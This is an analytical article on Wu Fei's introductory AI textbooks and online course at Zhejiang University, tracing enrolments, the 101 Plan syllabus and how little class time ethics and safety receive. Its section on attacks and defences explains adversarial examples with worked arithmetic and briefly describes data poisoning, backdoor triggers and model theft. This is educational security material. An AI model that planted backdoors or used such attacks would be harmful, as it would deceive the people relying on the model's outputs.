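# Wu Fei's introductory AI textbooks and online course, and what they teach about ethics

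## The online course and the first textbook, 2018 to 2023

Wu Fei (吴飞) is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, who writes introductory textbooks on artificial intelligence and leads a free online course on the subject. The course, 人工智能：模型与算法 (Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms), opened in November 2018 on iCourse (中国大学MOOC), a Chinese platform for massive open online courses (MOOCs). Higher Education Press published a university textbook with almost the same title, 人工智能导论：模型与算法 (Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms), most probably in 2020. Wu has since edited another university textbook with Pan Yunhe, a senior figure in Chinese AI policy. In *Book Review*, a notice of the later book, Wu (2024) listed ten chapters, one of them on ethics and security. It is harder to establish how much ethics the earlier book and the course contained,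 and most of the evidence on both comes from Wu, his colleagues or his university.

### Wu Fei and the national plans

Wu was born in 1973 and had taught undergraduates for 20 years by 2021, according to *浙江大学拟推荐 2021 年度华五教学奖公示材料* (2021), Zhejiang University's public file nominating him for a teaching award. In *从关联分析到因果推理*, an abstract for a talk on causal reasoning, Wu (2019) listed his posts as vice-dean of the computer science college and director of the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and mentioned spending about ten months in the statistics department of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2009 and 2010. He has since become dean of the undergraduate school, according to Zhejiang University's *浙江大学跨媒体模型协同计算团队*, an undated profile of his research team that mentions a prize from 2024. His most important post for AI teaching was probably at the Ministry of Education,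 where he led the working group of its AI expert group from August 2018 to December 2020.

That expert group grew out of several years of state planning. In *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*, the slides for a January 2019 talk, Wu (2019) traced the planning to a study called "AI 2.0", led by Pan Yunhe, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering approved in December 2015. The study's members sent the central government a proposal in May 2016, and the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It is hard to tell how much Wu himself contributed. *Prof. WU Fei* (2022), a Zhejiang University news page about a different teaching award, describes him as having "participated in and witnessed" many of the country's strategic plans for AI. His slides list the leaders of the study's seven parts, and he is not among them, but he later served as an expert on the guidelines for the state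 research programme that followed the plan.

Two requests in these policies are relevant to Wu's teaching. In the 2017 plan, the State Council asked universities to set up AI degrees and develop AI as a "first-level discipline", the rank of a full academic field in China's graduate education system. It also encouraged them to combine AI with subjects such as mathematics, biology, psychology, sociology and law, under the label "AI+X". In its 2018 action plan for AI innovation in universities, the Ministry of Education asked universities for stronger textbooks and stronger degree programmes.

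In *人工智能及其交叉人才培养*, a set of slides from May 2023, Wu's colleague Chen Jingyuan (2023) counted 35 universities with permission to open an AI degree in the first batch, in 2018, and 440 by December 2022. Chen's yearly figures stop at 2021 and add up to 346. Each programme needed an introductory course, and most had to find material for it in a hurry. Chen also described textbooks as a matter of state authority, which helps to explain why a ministry would concern itself with them.

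### The online course

Wu's course opened on 5 November 2018, five months after the ministry had presented its action plan to the press. He also taught AI on campus, in a course of 48 class hours that Zhejiang University listed for the spring and summer term of 2019, when the second online run took place, and for each of the two academic years after that. Chen, who gives the online course the same title as the textbook, supplied a link for downloading its lecture slides free of charge and listed its runs one by one:

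| Run | Dates | Enrolments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 November 2018 to 11 January 2019 | 21,109 |
| 2 | 4 March to 3 June 2019 | 17,238 |
| 3 | 23 September 2019 to 7 January 2020 | 18,879 |
| 4 | 15 February to 9 June 2020 | 29,191 |
| 5 | 21 September 2020 to 6 January 2021 | 6,665 |
| 6 | 22 March to 5 July 2021 | 19,741 |
| 7 | October 2021 to January 2022 | 13,244 |
| 8 | 1 March to 20 June 2022 | 9,101 |
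| 9 | 12 September 2022 to 2 January 2023 | 8,506 |

The first nine runs had 143,674 enrolments in total. Chen put the total at 150,000 while the tenth run, from 20 February to 12 June 2023, was open. The two figures are consistent, since the tenth run would have needed about 6,300 enrolments to make up the difference, slightly fewer than the ninth had. The figure of 250,000 on another of Chen's slides covers both Wu's course and one on design thinking, so it isn't a later total for Wu's course alone.

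Other figures agree less well. In January 2019 Wu reported 21,329 enrolments for the first run, 220 more than Chen did four years later. The difference is one per cent and might only reflect learners who left the course or closed their accounts. The gap is larger in the 2021 award file, where Zhejiang University reported nearly 150,000 enrolments and, a few lines later, seven runs. Chen's figures for the first seven runs come to 126,067, and the seventh did not end until January 2022. The university may have rounded up generously or included learners from outside iCourse. Chen's list is safer to rely on because it gives a figure for every run and those figures support the total.

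Enrolment also declined over time, which the running total doesn't show. The first four runs accounted for 60 per cent of all enrolments up to January 2023. The largest was in the spring of 2020, in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Chinese universities had moved their teaching online, and that probably explains part of the peak. Enrolment then dropped to 6,665, recovered in the spring of 2021 and fell in each of the next three runs. The eighth and ninth runs together drew fewer people than the first. Chen doesn't explain the decline, but by then there were presumably many more Chinese courses on AI to choose from.

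These numbers don't measure how many people learned anything from the course. Joining a free MOOC commits the learner to nothing, so some of those enrolled may never have opened a lecture. A person who joined two runs may also be counted twice. Chen's list has no column for learners who finished, and neither Wu's slides nor the award file gives a completion rate or a count of certificates. The enrolment record stops in 2023. Wu still wrote about the course in the present tense in August 2024, but gave no enrolment figure for the runs since Chen's talk.

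The Ministry of Education included the course in its first batch of "national first-class undergraduate courses", in the category for online courses. Wu, Chen and the university all mention the label, but none of them explains why the ministry awarded it. The label is evidence that the ministry thought well of the course, but it does not indicate whether the course covered ethics.

### The 2020 textbook

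Zhejiang University has given two publication dates for the book. In a 2021 award file, it listed the publisher as Higher Education Press and the date as May 2020, but on a 2022 news page it gave the date as autumn 2019. The award file is more credible, if only because it is more exact. It lists a publisher and a month for both this book and a school textbook by Wu, which it dates to December 2019. The writer of the news page mentions both books within a few lines and may have confused their dates. Only the imprint page of a first printing would settle the question. If May 2020 is right, the online course was already in its fourth run when the book appeared, and students in the first three runs had no published textbook by Wu to go with it.

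According to Zhejiang University's news page, the book had within three years "been reprinted in its third edition". This more likely means a third printing than a third edition. The word "reprinted" suggests as much, and two revisions in three years (or little more than two, if the book dates from May 2020) would be unusual for a university textbook. Neither Chen in 2023 nor Wu in 2024 mentioned a revised edition. The page is in English, and a translator could easily have confused the Chinese terms for an edition and a printing. However, the wording is the university's own and has not been corrected. If there was a third edition, Wu revised the text twice, and there are three versions to compare for what the book teaches about ethics.

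The university also describes the book as "widely used" in undergraduate and graduate teaching in China. The article containing this description celebrates an award worth one million yuan to Wu, and it gives no sales figures or list of the universities that had adopted the book. Several printings in a short time would suggest healthy demand, but printings can vary greatly in size.

Wu wrote the book for a series planned by an editorial board that Higher Education Press had set up with the national advisory committee on AI strategy. Pan Yunhe chaired the board, and Wu was a member and one of its two secretaries. The board planned 25 volumes on theory and technology and ten on practice. In the series preface, Pan promised coverage of basic theory, algorithms, systems, chips, ethics and security, links with other disciplines, and applications. Chen put Wu's introduction first in the list of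 theory volumes. The list also includes two books on ethics by other authors, *Introduction to AI Ethics* by Gu Tianlong of Jinan University and *AI Ethics and Security* by Qin Zhan, Pan Enrong and Ren Kui of Zhejiang University, as well as a volume by Jiang Yugang of Fudan University on weaknesses that arise inside AI systems themselves.

### Ethics in the book and the course

The award file, the news page and Chen's slides do not include a table of contents for the 2020 textbook or a list of the online course's units. It is therefore not possible to say whether the book or the course covered ethics, safety or the social effects of AI, or what either taught about them. The ten chapters that Wu listed in 2024 do not settle this, because they belong to a different book, written for a later national syllabus.

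Indirect evidence mostly suggests that ethics was not central to the book or the course. Both titles include the phrase "models and algorithms", which refers to the technical core of the field. The standard curricula of the time had a similar emphasis. The Association for Computing Machinery, a US professional society, has issued model curricula for computer science degrees since 1968, and Chen reproduced what several of them contained on AI. The 1978 version had a course on computers and society, separate from its course on AI. The 2001 version divided AI into 13 topics, including search, knowledge representation, machine learning, computer vision, robotics and genetic algorithms. The 2013 version had 12. Neither list has a heading for ethics or social effects, although a heading as broad as "fundamental issues" could cover some of this material. An author who followed these lists would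 have had little reason to write a separate chapter on ethics, but it is not known whether Wu followed them in 2020.

Wu's talk of January 2019 is closer evidence, since he gave it eleven days after the first run of the course ended. The talk shows that he knew universities elsewhere were including the social side of AI in their plans and teaching. He described the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's new one-billion-dollar college of computing, and listed among its aims a change in education and research on AI policy and ethics. His outline of Stanford's computer science degree includes one course on technology in society. He also listed attention to AI as both a technical and a social matter among the four main tasks of China's own plan. Yet the lesson he drew for AI teaching in China was about the subject's technical content. He wanted AI degrees to become more specialised, and he worried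 that the knowledge they taught was fragmented and hollow. He proposed clarifying what the field consists of, encouraging work across disciplines and putting AI to use.

The university repeated this formula almost word for word in the 2021 award file, as the principle behind its plans for training students across disciplines. On the 2022 news page it became a call to "build solid foundations, promote inter-disciplinary studies and stress applications". None of the three versions mentions ethics. This shows what Wu and his university chose to emphasize when they summarized his teaching in a sentence, but a slogan is weak evidence of what a textbook contains. A textbook based on this formula could still cover bias or privacy.

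The plan of the series is harder to interpret. Introductory books normally summarise what specialised volumes treat at length, so the ethics books planned from Gu Tianlong and the Zhejiang group are weak grounds for thinking that Wu had no need to cover the subject. The series also had separate volumes on machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, and no one would conclude from this that an introduction to AI left machine learning out. If Wu's book did leave ethics to the others, students who took one AI course and read one book for it would have missed the subject, and those most likely to go on to a second book are those already interested in ethics.

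In August 2024 Wu named the later textbook, which has a chapter on ethics and security, as the main teaching material for the online course. He did not say whether he had recorded new lectures for that chapter.

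## How ethics and safety became a chapter, 2021 to 2024

The chapter on ethics and security in Wu's later textbook began as three class hours in a national syllabus. His team wrote the syllabus for the 101 Plan, a Ministry of Education pilot to rebuild the core undergraduate courses in computer science. Chen included an outline of the syllabus in the May 2023 slides, and that outline is still the best guide to what the chapter teaches.

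### The 101 Plan

According to Chen, the idea came from John Hopcroft, an American computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The ministry launched the plan at Peking University on 31 December 2021, with 33 universities. The name refers both to binary code and to the number that many foreign universities give their first course in a subject. At the launch, the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, thought the textbooks for ten core courses could be finished in two years. Chen's slides give a timeline of three to five years for twelve courses.

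One university leads each course. Its team divides the subject into about 50 "knowledge points", writes detailed teaching content for each, and produces one to three main textbooks. Experienced teachers also sit in on lectures and discuss them with the lecturer. Hopcroft and Wu (2024) proposed the term "portfolio" in *Future-Oriented AI Talent Training Program* for a set of course materials organised around knowledge points. A topic that becomes a knowledge point gets class time, a lesson plan and space in a textbook, while coverage of any other topic depends on the lecturer's interest.

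The ministry soon applied the method to other subjects. Yang Wei and Zhao Pei's preface to a set of articles on mechanics teaching, *力学“101 计划”专题序*, lists eight, from mathematics to philosophy, and a further group that started in April 2024. Lin Jing (2026), in *Zhejiang Daily*, counted more than 50 academicians among the chief editors of the plan's textbooks.

Wu leads the course Introduction to Artificial Intelligence. Chen lists its team of 40 teachers from 15 universities, including four from Zhejiang, and divides the work into three textbooks. Zhejiang leads the introduction, Xi'an Jiaotong University a book on AI architecture and systems, and Xidian University one on the models and theory of intelligent computing. Harbin Institute of Technology provides some confirmation of Wu's role from outside his university. Its undated notice of a prize application, *拟推荐申报北京市教学成果奖项目*, names him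 among the 21 people responsible for the computing plan.

Chen's list of the syllabus team includes none of the five authors engaged for the earlier textbook series' volumes on AI ethics and the security of AI systems, though they may have advised informally. The list doesn't show who wrote which part of the syllabus.

### The ten modules

The syllabus has 61 knowledge points, and each takes one class hour. Nine of them are advanced material:

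| Module | Core hours | Advanced hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory and Turing machines | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Knowledge representation and reasoning | 8 | 0 |
| 3. Search and problem solving | 7 | 0 |
| 4. Machine learning | 7 | 5 |
| 5. Deep learning | 7 | 2 |
| 6. Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0 |
| 7. Game theory in AI | 3 | 2 |
| 8. AI ethics and safety | 3 | 0 |
| 9. AI architecture and systems | 3 | 0 |
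| 10. AI applications | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 9 |

Ethics and safety has three core hours, the joint lowest of any module, alongside three others. That is 5.8 per cent of the core hours, or 4.9 per cent of the total if a lecturer also teaches all the advanced material. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has more than twice as much time. The ethics module has no advanced points.

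Chen lists four aims for the syllabus: a thorough grounding in algorithms, ethical awareness, skill with tools and platforms, and useful applications. Wu and his university did not include ethics in the aims they gave for AI teaching between 2019 and 2022, so this is a real change of emphasis. In his 2024 notice of the textbook, Wu puts "cultivating character" where Chen has ethical awareness, and later includes "ethical cultivation" in a list of qualities that students should acquire.

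Chen doesn't explain who proposed the module. By then ethics was part of official AI policy. On 25 September 2021, three months before the launch of the 101 Plan, China's national committee on AI governance (2021) published *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of ethical norms for AI. The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI systems. One of the six is to learn and spread knowledge of AI ethics, without understating or exaggerating the risks. The norms contain no penalties and no instructions for university syllabuses. They make an ethics module less surprising, but there is no direct evidence that Wu's team worked from them.

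### Trustworthy AI

In Chen's outline, the ethics module is a single line listing three topics: trustworthy AI, interpretability, and attacks on algorithms and defences against them. Since the module has three knowledge points, each topic probably gets an hour.

Trustworthy AI means AI systems that are reliable, fair, explainable, secure and respectful of privacy, though researchers differ on what to include. In the talk *人工智慧之安全及隱私* (2025), Chen Shang-Tse, a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, divides it into security, privacy and fairness. Under the Chinese norms, developers should make systems transparent, explainable, reliable, controllable and resistant to interference, with the aim of making them "trustworthy" step by step. If Wu's team used the term broadly, most of the ethics in the course has to fit into this one hour.

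Fairness alone could fill a chapter on ethics. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay it. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the syllabus.) A perfect model approves exactly those 90 people, so it approves group A twice as often as group B. If the bank wants equal approval rates and the same number of loans, it has to approve 45 people in each group. It then refuses 15 people in group A who would have repaid, and lends to 15 in group B who will not. Statistics can show that equal approval rates conflict with giving the same decision to everyone who would repay, but not which of the two the bank owes its customers. Under the Chinese norms, developers should review the ethics of data collection and algorithm design and avoid bias, but the norms don't define a fair result.

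### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a particular output. It is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive or negative. Take a classifier with weights (2, −1, 3) and the input (0.4, 0.5, −0.05). This too is an illustration, not an example from Wu's book. The score is

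2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.05) = 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.15 = +0.15.

The three terms in the middle fully explain the score. The first input raised it, the other two lowered it, and the first had a slightly larger effect than the other two combined.

A deep neural network cannot be interpreted so simply, because each input passes through many layers and interacts with the others. Researchers therefore use approximations. They may calculate how much the score would change if one input changed slightly, or fit a small linear model that imitates the network near a single case. Such explanations can help a developer discover that a model relies on something irrelevant, or help a refused applicant challenge a decision. However, they are valid only for similar cases and may mislead people about the network as a whole.

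*AI安全白皮书*, Huawei's white paper on AI security, traces the weaknesses of machine learning systems to their complexity and lack of interpretability. That can only be part of the explanation, because the small classifier above is completely interpretable and still easy to attack.

### Attacks and defences

An attacker who wants to change the label of that input needs to lower the score from +0.15 to below zero. The most efficient way, if no input may move by more than a fixed amount, is to move every input against the sign of its weight. With a limit of 0.05, the first input falls to 0.35, the second rises to 0.55 and the third falls to −0.10. The new score is

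2 × 0.35 − 1 × 0.55 + 3 × (−0.10) = 0.70 − 0.55 − 0.30 = −0.15,

and the label flips. Nothing about the classifier has changed, and no input has moved far. The attacker only had to know the weights, so in this case transparency helped the attack.

The same calculation works for any linear classifier. If each input moves by an amount ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Here the sum is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, so any ε above 0.15 / 6 = 0.025 is enough to change the classification. The more inputs there are, the less each has to move. With 1,000 inputs, weights of average size 2 and the same starting score, the threshold falls to 0.000075. An image has many thousands of inputs, which helps explain why changes too small for a person to notice can mislead a model. For a neural network, the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how the score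 responds to a small change in each input. Chen Shang-Tse's talk includes a well-known case in which a model identified a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, then classified it as a gibbon after someone added faint noise.

Altered inputs of this kind are called adversarial examples. An hour on attacks could also cover data poisoning and model theft, which Ji Xiaoyu discusses in *人工智能安全*, a lecture in a separate Zhejiang University course on the security of connected devices. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. A backdoor is a special case in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a mark on a stop sign that causes the model to classify it as a speed limit sign. In model theft, the attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Ji's lecture shows the kind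 of material that Wu's colleagues teach, but it isn't evidence of what Wu's chapter contains.

Defenders can generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right labels for them. This usually helps against similar attacks and less against new ones. Defenders can also try to prove that no small change will alter a result. This is easy for the classifier above, whose score stays positive as long as each input changes by less than 0.025. Halving all the weights would not raise this limit, because it would also halve the score. Comparable proofs for large networks are much harder.

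Huawei recommends combining defences against known attacks with stronger models and a safer architecture for the system around them. No combination is likely to work permanently. For example, *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, an open college textbook, describes how spammers moved from misspelled words to text hidden in images, and then to distorted images, as filters caught up with each trick.

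### The chapter in the 2024 textbook

The textbook, 人工智能引论 (Introduction to Artificial Intelligence), kept the syllabus's ten-part structure, with ethics and security still in eighth place. According to Wu, each chapter has exercises, programming questions on a training platform and an "extended reading" section on the history, present state or future of its topic. If so, students get more on ethics than just three lectures. Attacks on classifiers would suit a programming exercise. Zhejiang University and Higher Education Press, with other institutions, also released a language model that answers questions about the book.

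Wu published this account as a "book review", although he was one of the book's two editors, as the title of the piece makes clear. In the conflict-of-interest note, he disclosed that he sat on the journal's editorial board and said that other editors had handled the peer review. There is no reason to doubt the chapter titles he gives, but his praise for the book is no better evidence of its quality than a preface would be. The 2024 date for the book also comes from his review, which gives neither a publication month nor an ISBN.

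Wu's notice and Chen's outline give only headings, so they do not show what the chapter teaches about fairness, privacy, responsibility for harm, jobs or Chinese rules. The outline does not mention alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend) or loss of human control. The chapter may still cover them, since either could come under trustworthy AI, and the team had more than a year between Chen's talk and Wu's notice to revise the text.

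The module's Chinese title is ambiguous because 安全 can mean either safety or security. A University of Edinburgh lecture on AI ethics, *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the word with others from different languages under the heading "Security vs safety". Wu's English version is "ethics and security", which fits the topic of attacks. But a misaligned system could do harm without being attacked, and the material described in the previous few paragraphs does not cover that problem.

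The 2021 norms require AI to remain under human control and hold humans ultimately responsible for it. They give people the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to halt the system at any time. If Wu's chapter went through the norms in any detail, it would have touched on control, though perhaps more as a rule to follow than as a technical problem to solve.

### Two international comparisons

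The standard international textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its fourth edition has a chapter near the end called "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI", with sections on the limits of AI, whether machines can really think, and the ethics of AI. It is one of nearly thirty chapters, compared with one of ten in Wu's book, but chapters vary too much in length for this comparison to mean much.

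It is more useful to compare where else the subject comes up. Russell and Norvig discuss the risks and benefits of AI in their opening chapter. They also have two sections relevant to alignment, one on unknown preferences, in a chapter on decision-making, and one on inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a goal from someone's behaviour instead of receiving it from the programmer. Chen's outline of the reinforcement learning module includes Markov decision processes, the Bellman equation, the balance between exploration and exploitation, and deep reinforcement learning. These are methods for pursuing a reward that has already been specified, and the outline has no item on how to specify it well.

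Wu says that Russell, Hopcroft and Bart Selman of Cornell University reviewed the book, and he also thanks five Chinese professors for careful review. He doesn't say which chapters Russell read or what Russell thought of them, so we can't judge the quality of the ethics chapter from Russell's review. Hopcroft is not an independent judge, because he suggested the 101 Plan.

The other comparison is with the model curriculum of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In 2021 a joint working group of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began revising the AI part, and Chen summarised the 2022 draft. The draft has 13 units, including a new one on "applications and social impact". The working group wanted more attention to ethics, fairness, trustworthiness and explainability, and wanted every computer science student to learn basic AI literacy and critical thinking. Chen showed the draft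 immediately after the Chinese syllabus, so Wu's colleagues knew of it by May 2023, but it is unclear whether the draft influenced them.

The two units differ more than their headings suggest. The ACM and IEEE draft groups the social effects of AI with its uses in medicine, sustainability and social media. The Chinese syllabus has a separate applications module about building systems, including ones for machine translation and robot control, while its ethics module consists largely of problems that computer scientists can study with their usual methods. One advantage is that students can test an attack or an explanation for themselves, but the effects of AI on employment or public life are harder to place in Chen's outline.

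### Whether three hours are enough

Three hours are arguably too few. The loan example shows how quickly fairness leads to a choice that needs discussion, and there is just as much technical material to cover. *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety*, by Jiang, Ma and Zuxuan Wu (2025), is a whole book on risks, attacks and defences, roughly the subject of one class hour in the syllabus. Another textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, opens with a chapter on catastrophic risks that covers malicious use, an AI race, failures in organisations and "rogue AIs". Most of these have no obvious place in Chen's outline.

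Defenders of the syllabus could answer that an introduction covers every subject briefly. Machine translation, image classification, robot control and scientific computing share four hours. They could also point to the separate volumes on ethics and security, by Gu Tianlong, Qin Zhan's group and Jiang Yugang, in the same series as Wu's first book. Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s High-level AI Textbook Series*, an undated web page, counts 25 books on theory and 11 on practice in the series. Chen's lists, which were part of a writing plan, have the same numbers of titles, so the page may be counting some books that had not yet appeared.

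The comparison with applications is weaker than it looks, because students who get an hour on image classification have already spent seven on deep learning, including the networks used for it. The outlines of the other nine modules list no item on ethics that would prepare students for module 8 in the same way. The specialist volumes would help a lecturer prepare, but the syllabus doesn't require anyone to read them.

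More hours on ethics would help, but lecturers could also teach it within the existing modules. For example, they could introduce alignment by using part of the seven hours on reinforcement learning to show how a badly chosen reward produces behaviour that nobody wanted.

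## Use in universities and courses for students of every subject, 2019 to 2026

The ethics chapter in the 2024 textbook can only affect students who use the book, and there is little independent evidence that lecturers outside Zhejiang University chose either of Wu's university textbooks. At Zhejiang University, AI has become a required subject for undergraduates in every field, and the required courses have their own textbooks.

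### Evidence of adoption

Syllabuses are the best public evidence of which textbooks lecturers use, and four courses at other Chinese universities rely on books other than Wu's. The course with the title closest to that of Wu's 2020 textbook is a general elective at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Its course specification, *Introduction to AI Models and Algorithms* (2025), lists only English-language textbooks, on AI algorithms, mathematical modelling and the programming language Julia. None of the 16 weeks of lectures is about ethics.

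Shanghai Jian Qiao University chose a book by Liu Peng and Zhang Yuhong for third-year computer science students, according to its syllabus *人工智能概论* (2024). Higher Education Press published that book in May 2020, probably the same month as Wu's, so lecturers could choose between at least two new introductions from the same publisher. The Sichuan University-Pittsburgh Institute uses Russell and Norvig's textbook, according to its *CS 1571 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

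Jiangnan University has written its own textbook, which Fang Wei, who teaches there, outlined in the slides *国内外人工智能通识课程建设实践* (2026). The last of its eight chapters covers ethics, including the risks of data, algorithms and applications. Fang also recommends 16 hours of study in an online general AI course shared by five leading universities in East China. Zhejiang is one of the five, so some of Wu's teaching may reach Jiangnan, but Fang doesn't name the lecturers.

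Four courses are too few to show how widely Wu's books are used. The *Economic Daily* article *AI进课堂，如何坚守教育本质？* (2026) cites a count of more than 600 undergraduate universities and nearly 800 vocational colleges with AI-related programmes. Wu's books could be standard at a hundred of them without appearing in any of these four syllabuses. The most likely users are the 15 universities whose teachers helped write the 101 Plan syllabus, though that doesn't oblige them to adopt the book. Wu's books also face strong competition. In *高校人工智能通识课改革探讨与系列教材建设经验分享*, Lin Ziyu (2026) of Xiamen University presented four general textbooks from his team alone, two for universities revising an old computing course and two for those starting a new AI course. For now, the only evidence that the 2020 textbook is "widely used" is Zhejiang University's statement.

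The publication date of Wu's school textbook, 人工智能初步, doesn't by itself show which schools use it or what it teaches about AI and society. Wu has also written a popular book, 走进人工智能, which Ji Yuya (2025) included as further reading in the *Zhejiang Daily* report *人人学AI，怎么教才对*. The book's motto includes keeping to the rules of AI as well as understanding and practising it. The newspaper describes its four themes as the history of AI, its techniques, research across disciplines and the training of talent.

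### The AI+X micro-program

In 2021 six universities started a joint certificate in AI for students of other subjects: Zhejiang, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing, Tongji and the University of Science and Technology of China. Undergraduates and graduate students could join unless they were studying AI, computer science or software engineering. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design of Embedded Interdisciplinary Educational Program*, set out the requirements, which add up to at least seven courses and 12 credits:

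| Part of the program | Minimum courses | Minimum credits |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations: machine learning, programming frameworks, lectures on current research | 3 | 6 |
| Specialised courses from at least two of six areas | 2 | 4 |
| Practical courses, mostly with companies | 1 | 1 |
| AI and other disciplines | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 12 |

Students who need them can also take non-credit preparatory courses in programming and data structures. Teaching is online, through MOOCs, live classes and Mo, a training platform that Zhejiang University built.

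AI Ethics is one of ten one-credit options in the last part of the program, alongside courses such as AI and law, intelligent finance, and AI and pharmacy. A student who takes the minimum number of credits and chooses ethics spends a twelfth of them on it, a larger share than the ethics module has in the 101 Plan syllabus. Students can also earn the certificate without taking any course on ethics, for example by choosing finance instead. Lecturers in other courses may still discuss ethics, and AI and law seems a natural place to do so, but one professor's example from that course was about using public court judgments to find tasks that AI could help with.

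It is unclear how much of Wu's material the program uses. Zhejiang University teaches the foundation course, Introduction to AI General Knowledge. Wu's online course would suit the format, but Zhang and colleagues mention neither his course nor his books. The program and the 2024 textbook do share a rationale. *AI+X micro-program fosters interdisciplinary skills in China* (2021) introduced the program in *Communications of the ACM*, whose summary of the article describes AI as interdisciplinary by nature and powerful because it can accelerate research "exponentially". Wu used almost the same words in his notice of the textbook.

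More than 2,000 students applied for the 300 places in the program's first intake. By the time of the 2024 case study, 66 students from that intake had completed the program. That is 22 per cent if every place was filled, though some of the other students may still have been studying.

In the case study, more than 84 per cent of those who finished the program were going on to further study, over half of them in fields related to AI. The program may not explain these figures, because there was no comparison group and students who complete seven extra courses were probably ambitious to begin with. Zhang and colleagues all work at Zhejiang University and belong to a project whose members helped to run the program. They interviewed five teachers and no students.

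Yuan Luotian, a second-year chemistry student at Zhejiang, wrote to Wu in December 2019 to ask how to use AI in making drugs. Ji Yuya recounts that the university had no AI courses designed for students like him. Yuan took computer science electives and later the micro-program. Wu at first turned him down, but two and a half years after his email, Yuan became Wu's first doctoral student without a computing degree.

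In March 2025 the program became a "micro-major", with a certificate from five universities. Tongji is no longer listed. Zhejiang University's *Top 5 universities in East China unite to launch revolutionary “AI+X” micro-major* (2025) describes courses in programming, algorithms, AI principles and applications, along with hackathons and research workshops. The partners also plan to extend the program to central and western China. The announcement doesn't mention ethics or safety, but it is publicity rather than a course list, so the ethics elective may well still be offered.

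### Required courses at Zhejiang University

The micro-program's first intake was a few hundred students at most. In March 2024 Zhejiang University set up a centre for AI education to develop courses for everyone. After a pilot semester, the university made AI Fundamentals a requirement for students who had entered in 2024. Nearly 3,000 of them took it in spring 2025, in 58 classes. The 67 teachers came from 29 colleges, and only a few were computer scientists. One of the teachers was Mao Ruohan, a museum specialist who spent five or six hours preparing for each 90-minute class.

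The course has three levels, and students can choose a harder one than the level for their subject. Gong, Chen and Ye (2025), in *Designing AI Literacy Curriculum for Multidisciplinary Undergraduates*, gave these details for the pilot:

| Level | Main subjects | Programming needed | Assessment in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Science, engineering, agriculture, medicine | Python or C | 67.5% exam, 32.5% project, up to 20% bonus |
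| B | Social sciences | Python | 60% exam, 30% assignment or project, 10% talk |
| C | Humanities and arts | None | 40% exam, 30% assignments, 30% project |

Zhejiang University based the courses on its own definition of AI literacy, published in 2024. One of its four dimensions is "human-centered ethics", which covers privacy, biased algorithms, false output from models and the alignment of AI with human interests. The university's general aims therefore included alignment, unlike the 101 Plan outline.

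Ethics became less prominent when the university turned this definition into courses. The four dimensions correspond to understanding AI, using it, innovating with it and engaging with it ethically, but Gong and colleagues describe the main aims of the three courses as "Understand", "Use" and "Innovate". None of the ten learning objectives they list mentions ethics. However, an undated Peking University web page, *Zhejiang University's General AI Curriculum*, includes awareness of ethics and social responsibility among the aims of level C. Half of that course is about tools, including four hours on language models and four on image and video generators. The discussion of how these tools affect research in the humanities could easily include ethics.

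The syllabus for level A, *人工智能基础（A）*, is more detailed and is available as a copy on a personal website. The course has 32 class hours over 16 weeks and is worth two credits. Its stated aims include knowledge of privacy, AI fakes, algorithmic bias, interpretability and the limits of AI. The university lists these under "ideological and political" goals, together with China's AI strategy and the country's strengths and weaknesses in the field. Students should also develop a sense of social responsibility and consider the ethical effects of their projects.

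Only one class, in the second week, is mainly about these subjects. It covers AI fakes, moral dilemmas, conflicts between ethical principles, survivorship bias and possible responses. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible, such as judging an investment method by the funds that didn't close. In the same two hours, the teacher also demonstrates applications, discusses AI's effects on society and China's policies, outlines the course and explains the group project. Even if the whole class counted as ethics, it would make up 6 per cent of the course, about the same share as in the 101 Plan syllabus. AI fakes come up again in week 13, when students explain their causes and harms and how to prevent them.

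The stated aims include teaching students about bias, privacy and interpretability, but the timetable does not list any of these as a topic for the ethics class or any later one. None of the seven lab exercises deals with ethics either. In the last lab, students work with a fine-tuned language model, which would be a good opportunity to explain how training shapes a model's behaviour and why the model may not behave as intended. The syllabus has no item on alignment, though a teacher could add it.

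Ethics has no separate marks in the assessment either. The final exam counts for 40 per cent and coursework for 60 per cent, split between lab work (25), tests (20), written assignments (10) and attendance (5). Students can earn a 5 per cent bonus through AI projects or competitions. Understanding of ethics is one of the course's "measurable results", to be shown in discussions and reports, but a student could probably do well without showing much of it.

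These weights differ from those in the case study, most likely because the course changed after the pilot. The syllabus includes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and a textbook from March 2025, so its weights must be the later ones.

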